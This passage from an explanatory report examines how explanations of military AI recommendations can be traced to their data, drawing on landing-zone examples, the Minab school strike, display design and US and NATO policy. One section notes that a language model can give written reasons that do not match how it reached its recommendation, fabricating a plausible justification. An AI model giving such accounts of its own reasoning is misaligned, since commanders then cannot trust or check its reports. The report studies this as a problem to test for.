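VIPER's success at Pong also relied on giving the tree the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as numbers, while the network that the tree imitated worked from the pixels. A military system could be built the same way, with an image network that reports whether a zone is clear of vehicles and a readable rule that uses the report to make a recommendation. Anyone could then check the rule, but if the network wrongly reported a zone as clear, the rule would carry that error into the recommendation.

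## Tracing a recommendation to its data and assumptions

A readable rule still produces a wrong recommendation if its input is wrong. Heatmaps and decision trees both start from the values the model received, so neither helps an officer tell whether those values were true. To check them, she has to trace the recommendation back to the feature that mattered, then to the calculation behind that feature, and then to the report or image the calculation used, along with its date and some indication of its reliability.

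### From the score to the patrol report

The system would still recommend the landing zone if its slope were not gentle, so the officer can check the slope later. The recommendation would reverse if the zone were not near enough or not clear of the enemy. She can check the distance on a map in a minute, but the enemy moves, so she first traces the data used to judge that the zone is clear.

No sensor measures clearance directly. Suppose the software finds the nearest reported missile launcher and counts a zone as clear if the launcher is more than 10 kilometres away. The full chain might then look like this.

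| Step | What the officer looks for | Landing zone |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | The output and the threshold | Score of 90, threshold of 60 |
| Influential feature | A feature whose loss would reverse the recommendation | Clear of the threat (C = 1) |
| Derived quantity | The calculation that produced the feature | Nearest reported launcher 14 km away, limit 10 km |
| Source record | The report or image behind the calculation | One patrol report |
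| Date and reliability | When somebody saw it, and how well | Ten days ago, at dusk, no second source |

At 20 kilometres an hour, a launcher would cover the 4 kilometres between its reported position and the limit in 12 minutes. If it has done so, C is 0 and the bonus for being both near and clear disappears:

Score = 20 + 10 + 20 + 0 + 0 = 50

The recommendation reverses. The heatmap had shown the officer that the threat mattered, but not that the report was old. C equals 1 whether the patrol saw the launcher ten minutes or ten days ago, so the score, the heatmap's colours and the answer to the tree's question, "clear of the threat?", are all the same. Converting the report to a yes-or-no value also discards the fact that the sighting was at dusk and had no second source.

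How old a report can be before it is unreliable depends on how the enemy behaves. Suppose the intelligence staff judge that there is a 5% chance each day that a launcher will move within range and stay there. The chance that the zone is still clear after t days is then 0.95ᵗ, which is about 60% after ten days. A commander who wants at least a 90% chance needs a report no more than two days old. The software could apply that limit, but somebody has to choose both percentages, and a limit that suits launchers would be far too strict for bridges.

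### Assumptions that neither display shows

A recommendation can be bad even if an officer can trace every input to a recent, reliable report, because some of the assumptions are in the system's design.

Probasco and colleagues recall that models that had successfully predicted shopping trends, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. A heatmap of one of those forecasts would still have divided the prediction among its inputs, without showing that the old patterns no longer held. Probasco and colleagues also warn against using software tuned to a single dialect of Arabic to assess social movements across the Middle East. They want commanders to ask, among other things, how developers collected the training data, how often they update it and what irregularities it might contain. Commanders can get the answers from documents and from the people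 who built the system.

What the system rewards is just as hard to see. An engineer might try to fix the stale-report problem by replacing the formula's yes or no with a probability p that the zone is clear. For a gentle zone near the objective, the score becomes 50 + 40p. With the ten-day-old report it is 74, so the system still recommends the zone. The score stays at or above 60 for 27 days, by which time there is a 75% chance that a launcher is within range. Few commanders would accept those odds, but the system would still recommend the zone because the formula lets a short flight and flat ground make up for danger. Attributions give the points for each feature, but they don't prompt a commander to ask whether safety and distance should be interchangeable.

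The threshold can also hide a danger. If the staff had set it at 50, the zone would pass even with a launcher in range. An officer who tested the stale report by changing C to 0 would see the same recommendation and might conclude that the report did not matter, although it would matter a great deal to the helicopter crew. She needs to see the score and the threshold as well as the yes or no.

A model has no feature for information that nobody collected. Lieutenant General Vipul Shinghal, a deputy chief of India's army staff, described such a case at a conference in New Delhi, The New Indian Express reported. A sensor detects movement in an area where there should only be troops, so the system treats the movement as enemy troops and recommends a strike. It has no information about a civilian evacuation under way there. The commander pauses and asks, "What does the system not know?" A heatmap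 would correctly highlight the movement as the reason for the recommendation. A careful reader of a decision tree might notice that it contains no question about civilians, but she would have to think of civilians first.

Some of the missing information does not exist yet. Probasco and colleagues compare the enemy's next move to a coin toss, whose result can't be known in advance even when thousands of earlier tosses have established the odds. With better records, the planner would know where the launcher was this morning, but not where its crew will take it tonight.

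### Provenance records and counterfactual questions

A provenance record helps with the last steps of the chain. It should hold each value's source, its time of observation, and every later processing step and correction. The time of observation has to be separate from the time of entry. If a clerk typed in the patrol report yesterday, a display showing only the entry date would make a ten-day-old sighting look recent.

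An officer can also use records of origin to spot false corroboration. For example, two intelligence summaries may both place the launcher 14 kilometres away, but if both drew on the same patrol, they count as only one source.

Provenance does not show whether the recommendation depends on a record, and an officer cannot inspect every record that a system such as Maven draws on. The officer can narrow the search with a counterfactual question, changing one fact and running the model again. For the landing zone, three runs are enough to show that the records behind slope can be checked later. Software could make these runs for every recommendation and list, oldest first, the records that would reverse it if they were false. The patrol report would then be at or near the top of the list even if no one suspected it.

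The patrol report's apparent influence depends on whether the officer asks what happens if it is missing or what happens if it is wrong. Suppose the software treats a zone with no reported launcher as clear. If she deletes the report, C stays at 1 and the score at 90, so the report appears to have no influence. If she instead changes the report to place the launcher within 10 kilometres, the score falls to 50. The difference between the two results reveals another assumption, that a zone is clear unless a launcher is reported there.

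Changing one record at a time can also miss a problem when two records support the same conclusion, such as the two patrol reports confirming a zone in the earlier discussion of occlusion. An officer who knows from their provenance that both reports came from one patrol can change them together. Neither tool can reveal a fact that is missing from every database connected to the system, even if it is recorded elsewhere.

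### The Minab school: what happened to the data

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike that killed* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its investigation by mid-October. Unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* said top officials intended to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, and a Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on. Most of what is known therefore comes from unnamed officials, though satellite images and video support parts of it.

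The building's history is the best-established part. It once belonged to the neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New York Times (2026) used satellite images to show that the building was fenced off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016. The images also show that the watchtowers had gone and that the building had gained three public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt.

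People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, nevertheless passed the building to Central Command with a code that marked it as military. They said that officers at Central Command then used the agency's outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike. Investigators did not yet know whether the agency had newer information, according to the same people.

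An official later told Associated Press that an American intelligence analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that too few of the agencies and staffs involved learned of it. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, relaying a Bloomberg investigation, says that an analyst recorded changes to the site in 2019 in a system separate from the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a similar account from the Los Angeles Times. It adds that the central database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and that its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The accounts agree closely, but they all rely on officials, mostly unnamed, some of whom may have spoken to more than one news outlet.

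If these accounts are right, the analyst's note was not linked to the building's entry in the main database. A heatmap of a recommendation to strike the building could have accurately shown that the model relied mainly on the building's military classification. An officer who traced that classification to the database entry could have seen that the entry was old, but she would not have found the note without a link to it.

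Cohen's CNN report *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* says that military databases carried warnings about badly outdated intelligence on possible Iranian targets, and that senior commanders approved strikes without heeding them. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) repeats CNN's account and describes the warnings as prompts to check the old intelligence again, but adds no independent confirmation. The claim that commanders did not heed the warnings is the most important one in the case for anyone designing an explanation, and it rests on one news organisation's unnamed sources. If it is true, the commanders had the information that a provenance record should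 supply and approved the strikes anyway.

A date on the screen helps only if the staff have time to act on it. If 300 of 1,000 targets carry such a warning and each check takes 20 minutes, the checks take 100 hours of work, or five hours for a team of 20. If each check takes three hours because an analyst must obtain and compare new images, the same team needs 45 hours. A headquarters can decide how to handle these checks before a campaign begins, when it is much easier to remove unchecked targets from the first day's list.

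This failure also predates machine learning. In 1999, the CIA used outdated maps to locate a Yugoslav arms agency and gave the military targeting data for the wrong building. The strike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. According to the New York Times, military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

### The Minab school: what the software did

The United States certainly used AI-enabled software in the campaign. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. It is much less clear what the software did with this building, and no official finding released so far establishes that an AI model selected it.

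Reports also conflict about the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model that works with Maven. The New York Times says that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes it as scanning and summarising documents. The Decoder writes that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. These accounts may describe the same function, since a looser retelling could turn a "point of interest" into a "suggested target". The Decoder's figure does not show that the school was among the suggested targets.

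In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to a common human mistake. Albergotti's sources agreed. They thought the compound had probably been on a list of fixed targets that analysts had compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Albergotti also argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school. But he is speculating about a check that may never have taken place. Image-comparison software can detect a new wall only if someone gives it an old image and a recent one, and the experts he consulted did not know whether anyone had requested such a comparison.

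Bloomberg's later investigation attributes a larger role to AI. *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the Hindustan Times' account of that investigation, reports that officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry said some Central Command personnel had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Free Press Journal reports that, according to people familiar with the contracts, the government remains responsible for the quality of the data it supplies.

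The accounts from March and from Bloomberg can both be true. The error may have been in a human-made database, and Maven may have worked exactly as its contract required, while officers may have relaxed their own checks because they believed the software was doing them. This would be an unusual kind of over-reliance, because Maven did not offer the check they relied on. A plain statement on the screen that the system does not verify the age of its sources might have corrected their belief, but a heatmap would not have.

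Speed and staffing probably also contributed. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, also drawing on Bloomberg, reports that Maven helped cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, and that no one from the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm reviewed the site before the attack. A former official at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence told the Associated Press that cuts had stopped the office's work on updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Target vetting, a separate and optional process, checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. According to The Decoder, it is unclear whether Central Command carried it out.

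President Trump is the main person disputing American responsibility for the strike itself. The preliminary investigation found the United States responsible, but in June he said, "I don't think it was us". By July, according to Cohen, he accepted that old intelligence or a mistake by American forces might have led to it, though he doubted any report could be conclusive. Cohen's sources also say the military never ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a noteworthy strike. An American official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review.

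Since the strike, Palantir has added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Zee News cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that the tools had already identified some anomalies. That is encouraging but hard to assess without knowing how many flags were correct and how many errors the tools missed. If Cohen's sources are right about the earlier warnings, it also matters who is allowed to dismiss a flag and whether they have to give a reason.

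Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The accounts of the Minab strike support that concern, whatever part AI turns out to have played, because a person approved the strike.

### When the recommender is a language model

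The landing-zone formula has three inputs, and an officer can trace each one. A language model might instead read forty patrol reports, weather bulletins and messages, then write a paragraph recommending a zone. The model has no fixed list of features, and the facts that matter may be anywhere in the text. It can provide a list of sources and a written reason, which need different kinds of checking.

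The officer can open a cited source. She should first check that it exists and says what the paragraph claims, because language models sometimes invent references. She then checks its date and origin, as she would for any other record. If the paragraph says that the zone is clear and cites the patrol report, she finds the ten-day-old sighting within a minute. A language model with accurate citations can therefore be easier to trace than a scoring model that displays only "C = 1".

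A model's citations can all be accurate even if it overlooked a newer report, among the forty documents, that places the launcher 6 kilometres away. A search for every document that mentions the area, sorted by date, would find that report. The newer report may instead be in a system that the model cannot reach, as the 2019 note on the Minab school reportedly was for the targeting database. In that case, the recommendation can be wrong even though every citation is correct.

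The written reason is harder to check. A language model produces its explanation the same way as the rest of its text, by generating a likely continuation of what came before, so the explanation may not match the computation that led to the recommendation. The model can write "because the zone is clear of the threat" only because planners usually give that reason, and so fabricate a justification without any intent to deceive. If the model writes out its reasoning before the recommendation, that reasoning can influence the recommendation, but so can parts of the input that don't appear in the written reasoning.

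Counterfactual runs can test such a reason. Each version of the request must be run several times because a language model can answer the same request differently each time. Suppose the model recommends the zone in 18 of 20 runs and always gives clearance as the main reason. The officer then edits the patrol report to place the launcher 6 kilometres away. If the model now recommends the zone in only 2 of 20 runs, its answer depends on the report, which is consistent with the stated reason. If it still recommends the zone in 17, the stated reason had little effect on the answer. She can also change something that isn't in the explanation. If moving the zone from first to third in the list of candidates cuts the recommendations from 18 to 9, the order of the list influenced the answer but was missing from the explanation.

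Twenty runs can reveal only large effects, and the officer has tested only two of many influences, so passing these tests does not prove that the explanation is complete. But the tests need no access to the model's internals, so a headquarters can run them on a contractor's product before relying on it.

A small surrogate tree is seldom practical for a language model, because the tree needs a fixed set of questions and answers, while the model accepts text of almost any kind and length and writes text in return. An engineer can get around this by narrowing the task. She could describe the eight landing zones on a standard form, require a yes or no, and fit a tree to the results. To test whether presentation matters, she could use five wordings and all six orders of the three facts, giving 8 × 5 × 6 = 240 different requests. A tree that matched all the answers would describe the model's behaviour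 on that form, but it would be poor evidence of what the model does when a planner pastes in an intelligence summary and asks for advice. The contractor could also make the tree obsolete by updating the model.

Probasco and colleagues object to how broad these products are. They describe demonstrations of an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, generates courses of action and sends commands to uncrewed vehicles. Its conversational style encourages operators to think of it as a companion and to give it tasks nobody has tested it on. They recommend restricting a language model to a defined set of tasks, which would also give engineers a fixed range of cases for testing its explanations. For example, a surrogate tree could be useful for a model that only compares landing zones from a standard form. An officer deciding whether to adopt the all-purpose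 version would need separate test results for each task her unit plans to give it.

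## Showing explanations to commanders and staff

An officer deciding whether her unit should adopt a system can spend an afternoon studying a decision tree, but a commander may have only a minute to accept or reject a recommendation. The display's designer has to choose who sees which explanation, when, and in how much detail, and whether that person can change the inputs to see how the score changes.

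### Training and planning

The US Army's formal planning method, the Military Decision Making Process, has seven steps. Staff receive a mission, analyse it, develop courses of action, wargame them, compare them, obtain the commander's approval and write the orders. *The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning* (Kase, Hung and colleagues, 2022) describes the process as taking days or weeks and counts its rigid assumptions among its weaknesses.

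That schedule leaves time for both levels of explanation at different steps. During mission analysis, when staff list their facts and assumptions, a planner can study the landing-zone tree and notice that it doesn't test for slope. During wargaming, she can move the launcher and run the model again. When the commander approves a plan, he mostly needs the score, the features whose change would reverse the recommendation, and the age of the underlying reports.

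Training allows even more time to study explanations. An officer who has learned the two-question tree in training doesn't need to see it during an operation and needs only a warning when the system's recommendation differs from the tree's. The material might reasonably be divided as follows.

| Time available | Main user | What the user can take in | Landing zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days, in training or before adoption | Officer who decides whether to use the system | The whole tree, with its fidelity by subgroup | Two questions, neither about slope |
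| Hours, in planning | Staff planner | All attributions, source records, repeated runs | Moving the launcher within range cuts the score from 90 to 50 |
| Minutes | Commander | Two or three attributions and the weakest source | Nearness and clearance matter most, and the threat report is ten days old |
| Seconds | Operator | One warning | Threat report out of date |

Some decisions leave no time even for a warning. Kase and colleagues note that events in cyber operations can move faster than people can follow, so people would have to guide partly automated software. An explanation is then useful earlier, when someone approves the rules the software will follow.

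Users can help designers decide what belongs in each row. The U.S. Army says that feedback from soldiers in regular experiments shapes COA-GPT, its experimental planning tool. Army experiments on agent transparency have examined how much information an agent should show, and other military studies have compared explanations shown by default with explanations that users open by pressing a button.

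### Decisions in seconds

Few people can interpret a heatmap while walking through a collapsed building. Wilchek, Luther and Batarseh (2026), in *From Explainable AI to Human-Centered System Reliability*, argue that heatmaps and dashboards are often too demanding for such work. They write about headsets that overlay information on the wearer's view, for soldiers, police and search-and-rescue teams. In place of an account of why the software detected something, they propose a cue that the wearer can read at a glance, such as a coloured border or a small symbol attached to the detection. The cue would show how reliable its source has been:

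Reliability = α / (α + β + γ)

Here α is the amount of evidence that supported the source, β the amount that contradicted it and γ the amount that was inconclusive. Suppose other sources confirmed 12 of a drone's reports, contradicted 2 and left 6 unresolved. Its reliability is 12/20, or 0.6. A new drone with three confirmed reports and two unresolved ones also gets 0.6, so it has the same colour even though its score is based on a quarter as much evidence.

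A source's good record also doesn't guarantee the quality of its latest report. If 19 of a patrol's 20 reports had been confirmed, its reliability would be 0.95, and the landing zone might have a reassuring green border even if the patrol last saw the launcher ten days ago. For moving threats, the cue would have to include the report's age.

Wilchek and colleagues let users set how cautiously the estimate changes. In their earlier simulation of search-and-rescue teams, participants who chose moderate or trusting settings had higher average trust scores and decided faster than those who chose cautious ones. The difference in scores is expected because the settings fed directly into them. Participants chose their own settings, so the faster ones may have been people who decide quickly anyway. They received reliability information mostly as speech or text, and the researchers leave open how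 best to show it in a headset.

### One suggestion or a range of options

A display can also harm decisions by recommending a single answer. In *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, Friesen, Borst and colleagues had eight pilots perform a navigation task with three displays: a basic navigation display, one that suggested a specific route, and one that showed all the possible routes. The suggestion significantly worsened the pilots' route decisions.

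In the landing zone example, the equivalent of a route suggestion is an arrow pointing to the zone that scores 90. A display of the possible solutions would instead shade every zone that is near the objective and clear of the threat. This would include the steep zone that scores 80, and a pilot who knew it had a safer approach could choose it. The shading shows what the system requires, so it explains something about the whole model without a decision tree. But it would repeat the error in the threat report across every shaded zone.

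Plans are harder to shade on a map because they unfold in steps. Kase and colleagues propose showing a three-dimensional map above a tree that the user can navigate, with the risks and rewards of a few key choices. Each branch of this tree is a move that one side could make, so following it leads to a predicted future, whereas each branch of the surrogates described earlier is an answer to a question about the inputs. A planner who mistook this tree for a surrogate would take the system's forecast of one battle as its general rule.

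Showing only a few choices keeps the tree readable, but the software decides which ones appear. If the enemy's most dangerous move ranks fifth and the display shows only four, the commander won't see it. A control for adding moves by hand would let a planner test a move that worries her.

### Changing the inputs and the weights

Changing an input tests a counterfactual, but changing a weight alters the system's priorities, sometimes with surprising results. Suppose a cautious commander raises the points for clearance in the landing-zone formula from 10 to 40 and leaves the threshold at 60. A steep, distant zone clear of the threat now scores 60, and a gentle one at the same distance scores 70, so the system recommends both. It now recommends four of the eight kinds of zone instead of two. The commander wanted more caution about the enemy, but he has also removed the requirement to land near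 the objective. A display listing every zone whose recommendation had changed would show this immediately.

Adjustable weights also make it easy to justify a choice already made. For example, a planner may favour a gently sloping zone that is near the objective but within range of the threat, and see that it scores 50. If she raises the points for nearness from 20 to 30, the zone scores 60 and passes. The commander should therefore see both scores and know who changed the weight.

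Adjustable weights might still improve decisions, but a test has to separate the effect of adjusting the weights from the effect of seeing them. A display with adjustable weights usually also shows their values. If its users chose better than people who saw only colours, they could have benefited from seeing the weights or from learning how the system worked by moving them. Comparing it with a display that shows the same weights but keeps them fixed would isolate the effect of adjusting them.

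Such controls suit a system with an explicit formula, because its designers can display the real weights. With a neural network, they would have to display estimated attributions, and adjusting those would not necessarily change anything inside the network.

### Where a wargaming agent went

The US Army's Engineer Research and Development Center worked on the harder case, an agent controlled by a neural network. The agent plays the red side in a naval wargame that planners could use to analyse courses of action. It was trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to earn more reward. *Artificial intelligence (AI)–enabled wargaming agent training* (Rinuado, Leonard and Morey, 2024) compares three ways of training such agents. The best was a Deep Q-Network, which estimates the future reward of each possible action.

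The center's researchers asked stakeholders what they needed to see and then built prototype displays for two users, a mission planner and the person who trains the agent. The prototypes included charts of training results, heatmaps of the agent's paths, pictures of weight matrices and graphs of ablation tests.

A heatmap of paths shows where the agent went. Typically, software counts visits to each square of the map over many games and gives the most visited squares the hottest colours. An attribution map shows which parts of the input affected a decision, so it can look completely different. Suppose a ship always sails around a minefield. The path map is cold over the mines because the ship never goes there. An attribution map for the ship's turn should be hot there, because removing the mines from the input would change the turn. A planner who read the path map as an attribution map would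 wrongly conclude that the agent ignores mines.

Path maps are still useful for checking behaviour. Rinuado and colleagues observed play that resembled two traditional principles of war, economy of force and mass (concentrating strength at the decisive place). A path map could show ships gathering in one strait, but not whether they gathered because the enemy was weak there or because the strait was the shortest way to the goal. A planner who wants to know what the agent would do against a stronger enemy needs to know which reason applied.

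A weight matrix is a table showing how strong the connections are between two layers of the network, and a display can draw it as coloured squares. It is easy to misread the colours as importance. A connection with a weight of 5 that carries a signal of 0.01 contributes 0.05 to the next layer, while one with a weight of 0.5 and a signal of 1 contributes ten times as much. Later layers can also cancel either contribution. The display may help someone training the network notice that part of it has stopped learning, but it is of little use to a planner.

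Ablation means removing something, such as an input or part of the network, and measuring how performance changes. If an agent won 70% of its games with a fuel reading and 45% without it, fuel would matter to its play in general. This is a model-level result, so the agent might still have ignored fuel in the move the planner is questioning. The ablation graph comes closest of the four displays to showing a planner what the agent depends on, if its labels refer to things she knows, such as fuel or enemy ships, rather than numbered layers.

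### Choosing between equally accurate models

Officers who buy or adopt a system often have to compare several models, and overall accuracy may not be enough to choose between them. Krueger, Manning and colleagues (2023) asked in *Enabling Understanding of Model Behavior by non-AI Expert Decision Makers* whether senior leaders need to learn the mathematics of AI to choose well, or whether a better picture of a model's mistakes would be enough.

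They trained three networks to identify cars in photographs. The networks were similarly accurate but made different mistakes, such as mistaking one saloon for another or confusing two models from the same manufacturer. One network received ordinary training. The researchers first trained the second to recognise body styles and the third to recognise makes, which steered their errors. Participants then had to choose the network that best suited their organisation's stated preference.

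The team compared two displays. The first, a standard tool called a t-SNE plot, shows each image as a dot and places images close together if the network represents them similarly. Tight clusters suggest that the network has learned what the members of a class have in common. The second, the team's own mistake structure matrix, groups errors by broad category. Its diagonal shows errors where the network got the particular car wrong but the category right.

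In an invented military example, two vehicle recognisers each label 900 of 1,000 images correctly. The 100 mistakes each one makes divide as follows.

| Mistake | Recogniser A | Recogniser B |
|---|---|---|
| One military vehicle taken for another | 45 | 30 |
| One civilian vehicle taken for another | 45 | 30 |
| Military vehicle taken for a civilian one | 5 | 20 |
| Civilian vehicle taken for a military one | 5 | 20 |

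A and B are both 90% accurate, but B is four times as likely as A to label a civilian vehicle as military. An officer could not see this difference in a heatmap of a single image, but she can see it in the table, which she can understand without knowing about neural networks.

In the pilot study, most participants chose the wrong network when they saw the standard measures and plots, and they did better with the mistake structure matrix. They were colleagues of the researchers, including officers with advanced technical degrees, so a lack of technical education does not explain the errors. But the researchers gave no sample size and described the results as preliminary. They planned the main experiment for Army acquisition professionals, who often have advanced degrees in subjects such as business and rarely know much about AI. The pilot doesn't show whether these professionals would benefit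 as much from the matrix.

The matrix also depends on someone choosing the right categories in advance. If the officer is concerned about ambulances, a matrix that groups them with all other civilian vehicles can hide a serious fault.

### After-action review for AI

The Army already uses after-action reviews to learn from decisions. It devised them in the mid-1970s, mainly to give soldiers feedback after training. A leader takes the group through what was supposed to happen, what did happen, why, and what to change. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of 61 studies that found a moderate benefit from such reviews. Those reviews assessed people, so the paper examines what the method could offer someone assessing an AI agent.

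Their version has seven steps. The assessor repeats steps 3 to 6 throughout the session, and the last column applies each step to a training exercise with the landing-zone system.

| Step | Question for the assessor | Landing-zone exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the rules | How will the evaluation work? | Review 30 recommendations from the exercise |
| 2. Explain the agent's objectives | What is the AI trying to achieve? | A score of 60 or more |
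| 3. Review what was supposed to happen | What should happen next? | The planner names the zone she would choose |
| 4. Identify what happened | What did happen? | The system recommends a different zone |
| 5. Examine why | Why did it happen? | She gives her own reason, then sees the explanation |
| 6. Formalise learning about these decisions | Would you let the AI make them for you, and what would you change? | Not until the system checks the age of threat reports |
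| 7. Formalise learning overall | What went well or badly? | She lists the conditions in which the unit may use the system |

The assessor commits to an expectation before she sees the agent's choice, and to a reason before she sees the explanation, because someone who sees a heatmap first can easily persuade herself that she would have picked the same features. Writing the expectation down makes a surprise harder to explain away. Assessors also note anything good, bad or interesting on index cards, so they don't have to rely on memory at the end.

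Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"*, report the first study, with 11 students who knew real-time strategy games but had taken no classes in AI. The students assessed an agent that played a custom version of StarCraft II, a game in which two sides build and direct armies. The agent made 22 decisions, and the students stopped to review every third one and the last, with a limit of five to seven minutes per review.

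The explanation was a search tree, a diagram of the moves the agent had considered. It showed the current state of the game, the agent's four best actions, the four best enemy replies to its top choice, and the state the agent expected to follow. It then showed one more round in the same way. Each action and state was labeled with the agent's estimate of its value.

In the second study, Dodge and colleagues compared this explanation with a shorter one that gave only the value of each available action. They produced the shorter version by hiding most of the search tree, so the agent made the same choices in both conditions.

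Participants said the review helped them organise their thoughts and reason logically about the agent. It also led them to consider the agent from many perspectives. They used the full search tree to show that some of the agent's predictions were false.

A false prediction can help an assessor locate a fault in an agent's reasoning. Suppose a planning agent sends a convoy across a river in the north because it expects the enemy's tanks to stay in the south. If the tanks move north and stop the convoy, the assessor knows that the agent misjudged the enemy. If the tanks stay in the south and the crossing still fails, the agent more likely misjudged the value of the crossing. An explanation that gives only a value of 0.8 for the northern route would give her little indication of which part of the agent's reasoning was wrong.

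Both studies were qualitative. In the second, the explanation varied but all participants followed the review process, so the study did not measure whether the process helps people find more faults. Participants' feeling that they thought logically is also weaker evidence than a count of the faults they found. The original Army review is a group discussion, while AAR/AI is for one person, who has no colleague to point out what they missed.

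People reviewing longer missions need a way to decide where to look. *Why did my AI Agent Lose?* extends the process to three levels: the whole episode, a single decision and the explanation of that decision. It illustrates these levels with a scenario in which an analyst works out why an agent lost a complex strategy game. *MIXTAPE*, a project by the software developer Kitware on explaining groups of agents, combines after-action review tools with decision-tree explanations and maps. The project plan includes controlled user studies of performance, usability and whether users' trust is appropriate.

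A headquarters would still have to choose which decisions to review, because at six minutes for every three decisions, 1,000 recommendations would take more than 33 hours. In an afternoon, it could more usefully review the cases in which the commander overruled the system or the surrogate tree disagreed with it, along with a random sample of the rest. A fault that everyone accepted without question would appear only in the random sample.

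## Setting the test that explanations must pass

Before a headquarters puts heatmaps or decision trees on its screens, it needs stricter evidence than a planner saying in an after-action review that the explanations helped her. Official American and NATO policies require people to understand military AI, but they do not specify how much an explanation has to improve a decision or how to measure the improvement.

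### What the American and NATO texts require

The US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. The "traceable" principle requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation, supported by auditable methods, data sources and design documents. A training course and a complete file of documents could satisfy it, because it covers knowledge of the system in general and does not require a reason for any single recommendation.

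Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, repeats this principle and adds to it. The latest published version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, notes that this clause was new and links it to the rise of deep neural networks. "Explainable by" means somebody must be able to explain the technology, but that person could be an engineer far from the headquarters.

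The directive's separate rules for what operators see require an interface that trained operators can readily understand, transparent feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. One example of an understandable interface is a display that separates the operator's actions from the system's. A display could meet these rules without explaining the choice of target. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) had required "traceable" rather than "transparent" feedback on status, but neither word requires a system to give reasons. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* interprets the directive as requiring that commanders and operators can understand, intervene in and override a system. Training could provide that understanding just as well as an on-screen explanation.

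The directive covers only weapon systems, so a tool that recommends landing zones or resupply routes falls outside it. The 2020 principles are broader and refer to the department's AI capabilities in general.

Both texts may soon change. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September, and in late July Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) described the update as pending. No new version appears to have come out since, so the 2023 wording is the best guide available. The memorandum does not name the 2020 principles, but it requires the department to bring all relevant policies into line with its own principle that AI should be reliable,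 robust, steerable and controllable. That list does not include explainability or traceability. The closest term is controllability, the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it.

Other recent American texts treat the subject mainly as record-keeping. Pentagon software development rules that took effect in September 2026 require teams using AI to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved, partly for traceability, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A Senate panel approved rules that would require autonomous weapons to keep records of target-selection data and logic, but these were still only a proposal when Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described them. The Pentagon also revised its unpublished targeting doctrine in April 2026. The doctrine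 calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but does not supply them, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report.

Explainability and traceability is one of six principles for the responsible use of AI that NATO adopted in October 2021. Under it, AI applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent, including through review methods, sources and procedures. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, dates the latest revision of the principles to July 2024 and treats them as current. The principle doesn't specify who has to understand the application, so either documents for a reviewer or a display for a commander could satisfy it.

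None of these published texts clearly entitles a commander to an explanation with each recommendation. But the 2023 directive instructs officials to write "concrete, testable requirements" for putting the American principles into practice. Such a requirement for explanations would have to state whose decisions should improve and by how much.

### Wood's case against relying on explanations

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, accepts that explanations help engineers but doubts that they do much for the soldiers who use a system. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. An anti-radiation missile, for example, homes in on radar signals, and a soldier who can predict when it will work doesn't need to know why it targeted a particular radar. Other weapons use AI simple enough to be transparent already. Some opaque systems do jobs in which Wood considers targeting mistakes unlikely,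 such as dogfights between fighter jets.

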